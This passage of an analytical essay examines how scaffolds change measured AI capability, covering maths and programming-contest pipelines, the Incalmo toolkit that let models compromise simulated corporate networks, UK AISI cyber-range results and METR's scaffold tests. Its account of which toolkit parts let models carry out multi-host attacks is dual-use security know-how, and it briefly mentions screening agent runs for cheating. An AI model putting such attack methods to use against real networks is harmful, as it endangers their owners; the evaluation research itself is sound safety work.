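The DeepMind researchers attribute the difference to the system's parallel lines of work, enforced reviews and tools, which may well have helped. On one problem in a separate internal test, the system turned a question about geometric tilings into a logic puzzle that existing software could solve, while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone attempted a much harder theoretical solution. But the standard scaffold limits the number of tokens, whereas Google's system had no such limit and could also call on Gemini Deep Think, a separate Google system for harder reasoning. The 29-point gain therefore reflects the new scaffold, the lack of a token limit and some help from a second system. The system solved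 three problems that no previously tested system had solved, but missed two that at least one earlier system had.

In September 2026, OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4, as the outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* This score is not directly comparable to Google's 48% because the problems were different. In June, Epoch AI had published a corrected version of the tier with 43 problems instead of the original 50, as part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

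This could have lowered the older score in two ways. First, if the 43 problems all came from the original set and included the 23 that Google solved, Google's share would rise to 53%. Second, the grader may have marked some of Google's correct answers as failures because it compared them with wrong solutions, but these can't be counted without the individual answers. GPT-6 Astra is still very probably stronger than Google's system on these problems, because faulty problems would have to explain nearly all of Google's failures to close the gap, but the exact size of its lead is unknown.

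Like ARC-AGI-1, the benchmark is now too easy to be useful for answering the other question. Putting GPT-6 Astra inside a system like Google's could raise its Tier 4 score by at most 2.4 points.

### Pipelines return on open-weight models

Hand-built pipelines remained useful for programming contests after o3. Researchers at the chip company NVIDIA built two new ones, and both greatly improved the performance of models that already reason at length.

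Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, used gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. Their pipeline, GenCluster, borrows heavily from o1-ioi. The model writes 5,000 programs per subtask, and the system generates test inputs, applies the same 75% rule to them and clusters the programs by output. It then runs a tournament in which one program from each cluster plays ten matches against programs from other clusters. The model picks the better program in each match, and the system first submits programs from the clusters with the most wins.

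They compared this with simpler rules on the IOI 2025 problems. The model, the candidates and the limit of 50 submissions stayed the same, so this comparison is a much cleaner test of selection than the one between o1-ioi and o3.

| Rule for choosing the 50 entries | Score out of 600 |
|---|---|
| Longest reasoning | 277.36 |
| Largest clusters | 299.87 |
| Random | 300.10 |
| Clusters whose outputs are most common among all candidates | 314.22 |
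| Tournament, with a random program for each cluster | 406.49 |
| Tournament, with the longest-reasoning program for each cluster | 446.75 |

GenCluster's full pipeline scored almost 147 points more than random selection, compared with a gain of 57 for o1-ioi. The contests and models differ, and GenCluster has the extra tournament, so the comparison doesn't prove that the benefit is growing. It is evidence against the idea that such pipelines stop helping once a model has learned to reason.

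In the first row of the table, choosing the programs with the longest reasoning did worse than chance for gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI used a similar rule with o3. o3 may have behaved differently, but this result makes it harder to argue that the simple rule explains o3's success, which probably came mostly from the model itself.

The full pipeline used twice as many tokens as random selection, because writing the programs took about 7.3 billion and the tournament took as many again. Spending the extra tokens on twice as many programs would not have helped random selection, which would still have entered only 50 of them, with the same average quality. The additional computation is useful only with a better way of choosing programs, so this is one of the few cases where the scaffold's contribution is fairly easy to separate from that of the computation budget.

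GenCluster's gold medal is less certain than the gain, because it passed the 438.3 threshold by about eight points in a single run. OpenAI had reported 533.29 on the same problems with a system whose methods it did not disclose.

The NVIDIA group then combined additional training with a new pipeline called GenCorrect in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026). GenCorrect works in up to five rounds. The model writes up to 200 programs per problem, and the system submits ten that differ from each other. In the next round, the model sees some of those programs, along with the points they earned on each subtask, and tries to improve on them.

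They applied GenCorrect to a small and a large model from NVIDIA's Nemotron family, after training both on programming contests. On IOI 2025, the small model scored 130 points with one attempt per problem before this training and 291 after it. GenCorrect raised its score to 468, well above the gold medal cutoff. The large model went from 304 to 502.

Much of this comes from having more attempts. With 200 independent attempts and the best result counted on each subtask, the small model scored 461 and the large one 505. GenCorrect reached about the same level within the official limit of 50 entries, though it wrote up to 1,000 programs per problem.

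The stronger model gained more from the feedback, which bears more directly on the dispute between absorption and headroom. After the first round it was slightly behind the small model, at 343.9 against 360.6, but it finished about 34 points ahead. Its score rose by 158 points over the later rounds, while the small model's rose by 108. This is only one pair of models, and they were trained differently, but if scaffolds mainly compensated for weakness, one would expect the small model to have gained more.

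The result reflects the model's training as well as the scaffold. The training included examples in which a model improves an earlier solution, which is what GenCorrect later requires. The result therefore fits the suggestion from Gundlach and colleagues that developers can train a model to suit its scaffold.

For IOI 2026, the team adapted the large model and the pipeline to the contest and ran them live under the contestants' rules on time, internet access and submissions. Their system scored 535.4, above the best human score of 498.27 and far above the gold threshold of 361.12. The run was unofficial, and the organisers did not supervise it. The system also used up to 760 GPUs, which gave it more computing power than the contestants had.

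For this run, the team compressed the model so that it produced text 3.7 times as fast, although its score from a single attempt on the previous year's problems fell from 59.4% to 52.8%. A test without the pipeline would have recorded a decline, but the researchers accepted it because the pipeline could use the additional programs. Their choice shows how closely a model and its pipeline can depend on each other. Not every refinement clearly helped, however. In five later runs, the standard version of GenCorrect averaged 521.72 on the same problems, and its best run beat the live score.

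General-purpose models have also improved. In Ficek and colleagues' tests on IOI 2025, gpt-oss-120b earned 40.7% of the points, or about 244, with a single attempt per problem. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from 2026, earned 66%, or about 396. That is still below the 446.75 that gpt-oss-120b reached with GenCluster, but GenCluster used 50 entries and GLM-5.2 only one attempt. A few more years of training may well close the gap without any pipeline, though developers will presumably build pipelines for the newer models too.

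### What an overtaken score can support

When a later model outperforms an old pipeline, the ability no longer depends on that pipeline. The people who built it reached that level of performance early, and others can now reach it by asking a model a plain question. For anyone using a scaffolded result as a forecast, the useful quantity is how much earlier the pipeline got there.

In these cases the gap was short. o1-preview came at most ten months after GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt. Land submitted his system in December 2025, and by July 2026 at least one general model had beaten the system's ARC-AGI-1 score. GPT-6 Astra's result came about four months after the paper on Google's co-mathematician, though the problems differed.

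In each of these few cases, a later model overtook the older system, so they probably make the typical lead look shorter than it is. They also don't show how much a good pipeline would add to the newer model. OpenAI reported no run of o3 with such a pipeline, and the newest scores on ARC-AGI-1 and FrontierMath Tier 4 are too close to the maximum to show a large gain.

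## Network-attack tests with and without a custom toolkit

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic came closer to a full comparison than OpenAI did with o1-ioi and o3. They tested a dangerous capability, attacking a whole computer network, by running the same models on the same simulated networks with and without a custom toolkit called Incalmo. Anthropic later tested a newer model without the toolkit.

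### How Incalmo divides the work

*Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) presents the toolkit as an aid for red teams, security staff who, with permission, attack their own organisation's network to find its weaknesses. A company network may contain dozens of computers, or hosts. The first host an attacker gets into seldom holds anything valuable, so the attacker has to move from host to host, keep track of the information found on each one and find a way to the data or machine that matters.

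In earlier systems, the model wrote every command itself. Singer and colleagues read the logs of such runs and found that 47% to 90% of the commands, depending on the model and network, had nothing to do with a successful attack. When the models pursued a relevant step, they got the commands wrong 6% to 41% of the time. A single mistake could end the attack, because an attacker can reach many hosts only through others. The output of old commands also filled the context, which probably made it harder for the models to stick to a plan.

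With Incalmo, the model writes a short program using five kinds of task, such as scanning a network or copying data out of it. Software with no language model inside turns each task into working commands and runs them. Other parts of the toolkit record what the attack has found, suggest routes to a target and keep control of the hosts already taken.

Anthropic compares Incalmo to a translator that turns the model's ideas into computer commands. That describes the interface well but leaves out that Incalmo also contains ready-made attacks on known flaws, so a model using it doesn't have to know how those attacks work.

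### The 2025 results

In 2025, Anthropic summarised tests of six models on ten networks of 25 to 50 hosts. One network closely imitated the one breached at Equifax, a credit-reporting company, in 2017. With the Incalmo toolkit, the models together fully compromised five networks and partly compromised four more. Without it, no model completed an attack, and the best result was a single file that Claude Sonnet 3.5 took from one network.

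Anthropic noted that the researchers built some of Incalmo's tools with these scenarios in mind, and that an attacker would need new tools to threaten real networks. It also noted that nobody was defending the simulated networks, and that the attacks relied on publicly known flaws, so the tests did not measure whether a model could discover new ones.

In a later version of their paper, Singer and colleagues expanded the test to 40 networks and used a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4. For the runs without Incalmo, they gave the model a command line and a prompt they wrote with an expert from a leading AI developer. Each setup had five attempts of up to 75 minutes at every network. They counted a network as a success if at least one attempt reached a critical host or file.

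| Result with Claude Sonnet 4 | Command line and expert prompt | Incalmo |
|---|---|---|
| Networks with at least one successful attempt | 3 of 40 | 37 of 40 |
| Networks where all five attempts succeeded | 0 of 40 | 28 of 40 |
| Networks where it obtained every critical asset | 0 of 40 | 9 of 40 |

Unlike some of the earlier gains, this one can't be explained by extra attempts or more time, because both setups had the same limits. But those limits don't fully account for Incalmo's conventional software, which does a lot of work that uses no tokens and would take the model many steps.

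The researchers also removed parts of the toolkit to see which ones mattered. In one version, models chose from 19 low-level actions instead of the five high-level tasks. Those actions mirrored the ones Incalmo uses, yet none of ten models succeeded on any of ten networks. In another version, models kept the high-level tasks but could no longer consult the record of the attack or the suggested routes. Each model then succeeded on between one and five fewer networks. Most of the benefit therefore came from letting the model choose high-level tasks and leaving the details to the software.

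A smaller experiment tested whether a model could supply those details. Singer and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 3.5 plan the attack while other copies of it replaced Incalmo's conventional software, with at most ten interactions per task. When the copies took over all the tasks, the attack failed on all three networks tested. When they took over only one kind of task, the attack could succeed on all three, depending on the kind of task. The model could already do some of the technical work, but not reliably enough to do all of it in one attack.

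### What an evaluator would have concluded in 2025

The results without Incalmo were a fair description of what someone with standard tools could get from the models, but a poor upper limit on what the models could do, because the same models did far better with Incalmo, a toolkit whose code the researchers published. An evaluator who had seen only the results without it would probably have judged that models were far from being able to attack a network by themselves.

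There were also signs that the plain test understated what the models could do. In Anthropic's published comparison of individual runs, Sonnet 3.5 searched the machine it had started on, decided that the environment was too restricted and gave up without scanning the network it was supposed to attack. Under METR's guidelines, an evaluator might call this a spurious failure and try again with clearer instructions. Clearer instructions would probably not have been enough, though, since other runs failed because the models could not write working attacks.

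The Incalmo results could mislead in the other direction. Someone who saw only these results might have thought the models could break into the hosts on their own, when the toolkit was doing that for them, and so overestimated the danger from an unskilled user with no special tools.

Incalmo also made it harder to see which models were better. Singer and colleagues tried ten models with it, and each succeeded on six to nine of ten networks. On nine of the ten networks, small models with Incalmo did better than large models without it. This matters for judging the risk from attackers who have the toolkit, because it suggests that a small model is good enough for them. The test without the toolkit is more useful for tracking progress between models once any model starts to succeed on it. Even in the first study, Anthropic could see that, without the toolkit, Sonnet 3.5 outperformed the smaller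 Claude Haiku 3.5.

An evaluator with both sets of results could have inferred more about later models. Anthropic infers from them that Sonnet 3.5 had the strategic reasoning for an attack but lacked the technical knowledge to carry it out. This slightly overstates the model's reasoning, because the toolkit also helped with planning and the model planned badly without it. But it does identify what a later model would need to learn, and models tend to gain knowledge of published flaws and skill at writing code through ordinary training. Anthropic's 2025 summary listed the general scaling up of models, better toolkits and fine-tuning as ways these capabilities could develop quickly, but it didn't estimate how long this would take.

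Anthropic also used Incalmo when it assessed Claude Opus 4 for release. Its May 2025 system card (a report on a model's testing and safety) for Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 treats tests with Incalmo as a key indicator of catastrophic cyber risk. Anthropic reports that Opus 4 did "generally" better than the older Sonnet 3.7 on three networks, without giving scores, and that it did not test Sonnet 4 this way. It concluded that neither new model showed catastrophically risky cyber capabilities. Readers cannot tell from the description how much better Opus 4 did or what result would have changed that conclusion.

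### Claude Sonnet 4.5 with standard tools

Anthropic stopped using the Incalmo toolkit with its next major assessment, "given the increase in model capability", according to the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (September 2025). The model had only a command line on Kali Linux, a free operating system that comes with standard security-testing tools.

In January 2026, Anthropic's red team reported that Sonnet 4.5 had succeeded in two of five trials on the Equifax simulation. Sonnet 3.5, released a little over a year earlier, had failed all five trials without Incalmo. The newer model immediately identified a known flaw and wrote a working attack on it from memory, using the kind of knowledge Incalmo had supplied to older models. But on five of the nine networks in the test, Sonnet 4.5 made no progress without the toolkit.

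| Equifax simulation | Standard tools | Incalmo |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0 of 5 trials | took data from all 48 databases in the published run |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 of 5 trials | not reported |

Once again, there is no result for the newer model with the older scaffold. Anthropic's statement that Sonnet 4.5 could not make progress on five networks "without" the toolkit suggests that the model could make progress with it, but neither the system card nor the January post gives any figures. Sonnet 4 provides some indirect evidence, since it is older and was consistently weaker than Sonnet 4.5 in Anthropic's plain tests, yet succeeded on 37 of 40 networks with Incalmo. Incalmo was probably still useful one model later, but these results don't show whether its benefit had grown or shrunk.

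The omission matters because Anthropic drew a conclusion about safety from the plain test. According to the system card, failure on the five networks indicates "a critical gap" in the model's ability to run an attack mostly by itself, "significantly reducing the risk of catastrophic harm". That conclusion is reasonable for attackers who only have standard tools, but much less convincing for those who can download Incalmo or build something similar, because the toolkit is designed to fill that gap.

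Anthropic had other reasons for its conclusion. Sonnet 4.5 solved almost none of the expert-level challenges in a separate set of cyber tests, and red-teamers judged that it could not conduct advanced or mostly autonomous operations. Success with Incalmo would also have been hard to interpret, because some of its tools suited the simulated networks particularly well. But the test would have been cheap. Singer and colleagues put the cost of one attempt at up to $15, so five attempts on each of nine networks would have cost at most about $675.

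In the same passage of the system card, Anthropic warns that specialised scaffolds become less necessary as models improve, which would make these capabilities spread faster and apply more widely. The company had good reason to add a test with standard tools, since most people would use the model that way. Keeping the Incalmo test as well would have shown what a better-equipped attacker could do.

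### How much warning the toolkit gave

Singer and colleagues first published their work in January 2025, and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September. In the Equifax simulation, models using the toolkit therefore succeeded about eight months before the release of a model that could sometimes succeed without it. That gives developers useful warning, but not much time to design and test new safeguards.

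The warning was less accurate for the other networks. In the first study, models with Incalmo at least partly compromised nine of ten networks. Eight months later, by the time of Sonnet 4.5, five of the nine networks in Anthropic's test still resisted a model with standard tools. The two sets of nine may not be exactly the same.

Even on the Equifax network, Sonnet 4.5 without a custom toolkit may not have matched Sonnet 3.5 with Incalmo. The January post reports that Sonnet 4.5 extracted all the simulated personal data, but Anthropic's side-by-side comparison lists "2+ database files" for its run and 48 for Sonnet 3.5's. Sonnet 4.5 also failed in three of its five trials without the toolkit.

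The Equifax simulation was probably one of the easier networks to predict. It imitates a famous breach that began with a well-documented flaw from 2017, so the training data very likely contained a lot about both. A model may learn what a toolkit contributes more easily when that is public knowledge than when it is the ability to keep many machines under control over a long attack. The Equifax result fits the absorption view, but the five remaining networks suggest that absorption will happen unevenly.

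### The AI Security Institute's 32-step network

Later models attacked other large simulated networks without Incalmo. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulation called The Last Ones. It has 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to taking full control of it, and AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete them. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the simulation has around 20 hosts, fewer than the Incalmo networks.

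In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview could not complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves the computers that control industrial equipment.

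A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, citing an earlier AISI report, had given two of ten. In July, AISI described the April results for the two models as some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had observed.

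Neither the April nor the May post describes the scaffold used on the simulated networks. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which reuses data from The Last Ones, describes the original setup as a standard ReAct-style loop with Kali Linux's tools and some additional cyber-specific ones. The scaffold shortened older context so that long runs could continue. If AISI kept this setup for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, as seems likely, these models had somewhat more help than Sonnet 4.5 did with its command line. The result is still good evidence that newer models can plan and carry out a long attack in a fairly plain scaffold.

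AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, roughly 17 times the 5.8 million or so used in the largest Incalmo attempt that Singer and colleagues report. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit, and AISI expects that it would have done better with more tokens. A much larger token budget may therefore now provide part of what Incalmo once did, because it gives a model room to explore, make mistakes and recover. However, two older models, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, failed to finish the attack even with the same limit, in ten runs each.

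A tight token budget can make a model look less capable than it is, as AISI's smaller cyber tasks show. To keep scores comparable over time, AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens on these tasks and uses a simple scaffold, and it acknowledges that both choices understate what the models can do. Under this limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt. When AISI removed the limit, the model also solved the sixth on every attempt. It needed only more tokens, but an evaluator could have spent months building an unnecessary toolkit for that task.

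These results are also limited to networks without active defenders. AISI's simulations had none and did not penalise models for setting off security alerts, so AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends tests with active defenders, partly because models may soon solve all the tests without them. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which included some defences in its tests, found that leading systems completed a substantial share of realistic attack tasks but were "far from reliable end-to-end attackers". Results varied a lot between runs, and the systems struggled with long chains of steps after the first break-in.

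Custom toolkits may again make a large difference on defended networks, where avoiding detection is a separate skill. Singer and colleagues suggest adding features for avoiding detection to Incalmo but have not tested them. Testing each new model with and without a toolkit is fairly easy, because AISI's *Inspect Cyber*, a free package for building cyber tests, lets researchers create several versions of one test with different prompts or tools. Building a toolkit that works against an active defence would take much more effort.

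## METR's tests of how much scaffold engineering adds

The Incalmo toolkit made Claude Sonnet 4 far better at attacking networks. METR tested whether better scaffolds help on a much wider mix of tasks and found small gains or none. The results conflict less than they seem to, because METR compared general scaffolds with one another, while Incalmo was made for one kind of task.

### Why METR needs good scaffolds

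METR is best known for measuring time horizons. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR runs each model on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long human experts take to do them. It then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success on a task from the time experts take. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

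For GPT-5 this is about two hours and 17 minutes, but its chance of success varies between tasks of similar length. Of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third and gives mixed results on the rest.

A poor scaffold would make the horizon too short, which matters because METR uses such measurements to judge risk. In its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR extrapolated trends in capability to put an upper limit on the risk from further development over the next six months. Suppose that a better scaffold would lengthen every model's horizon by the same factor. The trend would still have the right slope, but models would reach each level earlier than METR's chart suggests. If horizons double every d months and are all too short by a factor of c, the chart is late by

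delay = d × log₂(c)

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the doubling time on METR's original chart as four months. At that rate, if the measured horizons are half their true length, the chart is four months behind. If they are too short by a factor of 1.5, it is a little over two months behind. A scaffold that suited older models better than newer ones would instead make progress look slower than it is.

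As its guidelines suggest, METR picks and adjusts a scaffold for each model on a small development set of tasks, then scores the model on a separate set so that lucky results on the first don't inflate the score. An evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, including setting up access, running the tasks and checking the runs for cheating. The time spent tuning the scaffold to any one model is therefore probably modest compared with the work that goes into a commercial product.

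A single scaffold could not cover every model on the chart. When METR (2026) moved to a larger task suite and new testing software for Time Horizon 1.1, it re-estimated only 14 of 33 models, partly because some of the oldest would have needed major changes to how the scaffold calls tools. Most of the new estimates fell within the old margins of error, which is mildly reassuring about the software.

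Imperfect elicitation can only make a model look weaker, so in that respect a measured horizon is a lower bound on what the model can do. But a published horizon can still be too long, because chance can push the estimate in either direction and undetected cheating would push it up.

### The 2024 study of GPT-4 agents

In March 2024, METR tried to estimate how much modest extra elicitation could add to a model's score. It was concerned that a developer might improve a model between rounds of testing, or that someone might steal and improve it. The models are now very old, but the study is still useful because METR measured the effects of training and scaffolding on the same tasks.

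METR used versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 and built four scaffolds, each more elaborate than the one before:

- The basic scaffold had a short prompt and let the model run commands and Python code. The model had to write its actions in a set text format.
- The chat scaffold used OpenAI's own message format and its built-in method for calling tools.
- The third scaffold added tools for structured reasoning, editing files, browsing and looking at images, along with better prompts and fixes that made the agent more reliable.
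- The fourth had the model propose eight possible actions at every step. A second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings of actions, picked the best.

The 195 tasks included programming puzzles, server repairs, difficult science questions and rough numerical estimates. Each run had a budget of 500,000 tokens.

| GPT-4 agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Raw model, basic scaffold | 5% ± 2 |
| June 2023 release, basic scaffold | 30% ± 6 |
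| June 2023 release, most elaborate scaffold | 38% ± 6 |

The raw model had learned to continue text but had not had OpenAI's further training, which teaches it to follow instructions, among other things. METR says that training added 26 points, presumably using unrounded scores, and describes this as comparable to the gain from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in the most elaborate scaffold. The scaffold work added another eight points. The training multiplied GPT-4's odds of success by about 8, and the scaffolding multiplied them by about 1.4.

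The eight-point gain was not statistically significant, so there may have been no real gain. The real gain may also have been larger than eight points, because if the range of uncertainty is roughly symmetrical and includes zero, it extends to about 16 points or more.

Letting the basic agent run for longer would probably not have closed the gap between the two scaffolds. The agent with the rating model used about twice as many tokens per step, but METR found that success rates had levelled off by 500,000 tokens. METR didn't test whether several separate attempts and a vote would have done as well as the rating model.

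Scores were apparently easier to lower than to raise by changing the scaffold. METR also ran GPT-4 in two open-source agents, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct from the software library LangChain. Both did noticeably worse than METR's basic scaffold, even though that scaffold was very simple. An evaluator who had used either agent would have underestimated GPT-4 by more than a reader might expect from the eight-point figure.

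The comparison between training and scaffolding is somewhat biased against scaffolding. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, so the model's 5% score is probably too low and the measured gain from training too high. METR also never tested the raw model in the most elaborate scaffold. And OpenAI could train the full model, whereas METR had only OpenAI's public fine-tuning service and didn't try some obvious methods, such as training the agent on human demonstrations.

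METR tentatively concluded that it is not easy to raise a model's capability dramatically once its developer has competently trained it to act as an agent. But it expected "substantial headroom to remain", particularly for dangerous tasks unlike anything OpenAI had trained for. The study supports the forum participant's claim that METR's scaffold work had gained little compared with waiting for better training, but it doesn't show that better-trained models benefit less from scaffolds.

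### Two products against METR's own scaffolds

In February 2026, Nikola Jurkovic of METR addressed the doubt about commercial coding products by publishing a comparison of four scaffolds. It appeared in METR's *Notes*, a series that the organisation describes as rough and unpolished.

ReAct, the simple loop of action and result described earlier, is the plainest of them. Triframe, which METR first built for o1-preview, has one copy of the model give advice on strategy, several others propose actions in parallel, and several more compare and rate the proposals. It then carries out only the highest-rated action. The best scaffold from 2024 worked similarly, but it used a model trained on human ratings to rate the actions.

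Codex is similar to ReAct. METR describes Codex as a simple loop with a more sophisticated tool for editing files. Claude Code also has a simple main loop, but it can start helper agents to search code or plan the next steps. Both products give the model far longer instructions than METR's scaffolds do, including to keep a to-do list on long tasks.

METR had already measured time horizons for Claude Opus 4.5 with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe. Jurkovic ran Opus 4.5 with Claude Code and GPT-5 with Codex on the same suite. He modified both products slightly to show the model how many tokens it had left and to retry requests that timed out.

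| Model | ReAct | Triframe | Product scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | existing measurement | seemed worse than ReAct in preliminary runs | Claude Code, ahead of ReAct in 50.7% of bootstrap samples |
| GPT-5 | seemed worse than Triframe in preliminary runs | existing measurement | Codex, ahead of Triframe in 14.5% of bootstrap samples |

A bootstrap estimates how much a result depends on the tasks and runs that happened to be in the test. A computer draws a new set of results at random from the real ones, allowing repeats, so some count more than once and others not at all. It calculates both horizons from the new set, records which is longer, and repeats the process many times.

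METR reports no statistically significant difference between Claude Code and ReAct or between Codex and Triframe. Claude Code came out ahead of ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, almost an even split, whereas a clearly better scaffold would have been ahead in nearly all of them. Codex came out ahead of Triframe in 14.5%, so Triframe had the longer horizon in roughly 85%. That leans towards Triframe, but for the difference to be significant at the conventional 5% level, Codex would have to be ahead in fewer than 2.5% of samples or more than 97.5%.

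These percentages don't measure the share of tasks on which the product did better or how large the differences are. A scaffold that lengthened the horizon by just one minute in every sample would score 100%.

In METR's preliminary runs, Opus 4.5 did better with the plain loop and GPT-5 with the elaborate one, as the pairing view would lead one to expect. This also means that Jurkovic compared each product with whichever of METR's two scaffolds seemed to suit the model better. Comparing Codex with ReAct, which it closely resembles, might have shown little difference for GPT-5, or even an advantage for Codex. An evaluator who used only ReAct could then have concluded that product scaffolds are at least as good as simple ones, without learning that a different general scaffold might be better for GPT-5 than Codex or ReAct.

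### Budgets, scoring faults and odd behaviour

To check whether Claude Code or Codex had scored poorly because they were badly connected to the test, Jurkovic read the records of runs on tasks where they had done much worse than METR's scaffolds. In some of those runs, the scoring code had rejected correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks, so METR re-scored them. METR also used a language model to look for cheating in all the runs and had people review the ones the model flagged.

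This search was designed to find faults that hurt the products, so it was less likely to find any that helped them. That makes the lack of a clear advantage somewhat more convincing. One remaining inconsistency is that, because of a scoring problem, both agents attempted one of the 69 task groups in HCAST, METR's main source of tasks, without the messages about remaining tokens.

A shortage of tokens was a more serious worry. METR limited each run to 8 million tokens for Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5, whichever scaffold the model used. Equal budgets are fair in one sense, but they can penalise a scaffold that needs more tokens to get started. To check whether tokens were running short, Jurkovic recalculated the scores as if each run had stopped at various earlier points, counting unfinished runs as failures. An agent that is short of tokens may submit many answers just before the limit,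 and its score will still be rising when the budget runs out.

The curve for Opus 4.5 with Claude Code had not levelled off as much as he would have liked, so he ran that combination again with 32 million tokens, four times the original limit. The preliminary horizon barely changed, so the original token limit probably doesn't explain why Claude Code failed to beat ReAct. The rerun tested only how Claude Code uses extra tokens by default. A scaffold that split 32 million tokens across four separate attempts and chose well among them might have gained more, as GenCluster did in programming contests.

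Some of the remaining failures came from how the products and models interacted. GPT-5 with Codex often ended a run with a short report to a nonexistent user, for example offering to save its changes to the project's version history. Jurkovic suspects that the model didn't realise it was in a fully automated test, and that the lack of any conversation may have been unfamiliar to it.

Opus 4.5 with Claude Code sometimes stuck too closely to a plan. In one run it wrote a four-step plan, found at the last step that its solution was not very good, and submitted it anyway. Jurkovic wonders whether the model tends not to revisit items it has ticked off a list. To-do lists, which Claude Code has and ReAct lacks, help programmers follow the work but may have hurt the agent here, though a few runs are not enough to establish this.

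In another task, the agent could query a function only a limited number of times. In several runs, Opus 4.5 used up most of its queries with a script that didn't print the results, so it learned nothing from them. A scaffold made for this task could have prevented this by warning the agent or recording every result automatically.

### What the comparison leaves open

The February test covered only two models, both from 2025. METR had also tried Claude Code with Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4, and Codex with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and had not seen major improvements. In a reply to the forum post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a METR staff member said METR had also tested other scaffolds from the research literature. METR now includes Claude Code and Codex among the scaffolds it may choose for a new model.

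The experiment with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is relevant to another limit of the study, which tested the Codex scaffold with ordinary GPT-5. GPT-5-Codex, OpenAI's version of GPT-5 for coding, might work much better with that scaffold. METR finds this plausible but doubts that switching models would more than double the time horizon. It also thinks small changes to the products, such as telling the agent not to give up early, could help moderately.

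A doubling is a generous cutoff for calling an effect small, since it equals about four months of progress at the rate given above. METR (2026) notes in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* that its margins of error often extend by a factor of two in each direction. A comparison between two scaffolds should be more precise than that, because an unusually hard set of tasks lowers both scores. Still, a test like this one could easily miss a gain of about 20%. The result is good evidence that product scaffolds don't make models several times more capable on these tasks, but weak evidence against a moderate benefit.

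METR's explanation, that people normally use the products interactively, is plausible. A person can answer a question, reject a bad plan or point out that the agent has ignored a file, but METR's tests don't allow this. Automatic scoring may also miss some of the products' strengths. In another note, published in March 2026, METR found that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the recent agents' solutions that passed the tests of the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. METR adds that these agents had no human feedback and might have done better with more elicitation. A product that writes tidier code could therefore be more useful to a programmer without scoring higher. For a safety team, the result of METR's autonomous tests applies best to threats in which an agent works alone.

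More important for the dispute over bespoke scaffolds, the comparison didn't include one. All four scaffolds are general systems for writing software or using a computer, and the tasks in METR's suite are varied. Incalmo could add so much partly because its 40 networks repeatedly required the same few operations, which the researchers could build into software once. A scaffold for all of METR's tasks would have far fewer shared steps to automate. Even a very good tool for one group of tasks would barely change a horizon that depends on dozens of other groups.

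This averaging works for measuring general progress but can hide the case that matters most for safety, in which an attacker needs help with one kind of task and can build a scaffold for it. METR could test this case by choosing a few groups of related tasks, giving a team several weeks to build a scaffold using some of the tasks, and scoring it on the rest against ReAct and Triframe with equal budgets. If the gain was small here too, that would be much stronger evidence against the headroom view than the February result is.

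### Newer models and harder tasks

Such tests became harder to run as models began to solve the longest tasks in METR's suite. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that METR's time horizon estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, and without enough failures METR could not place an upper limit on its horizon. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned the same day that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

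At this level, ordinary statistical choices can change the result more than a scaffold might. METR reports that fitting other reasonable curves lowers recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%, and that leaving out the publicly available tasks lowers Opus 4.6's by 40%. A better scaffold also has little room left to raise the best models' scores, as with ARC-AGI-1.

One contributor to the discussion of *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argued that most work taking a person more than 16 hours is not fully self-contained, which complicates the obvious solution of using longer tasks. The contributor thought METR might eventually stop maintaining the time horizon in its original form. Possible replacements included having AI judges estimate task difficulty, which would avoid paying people to complete the tasks.

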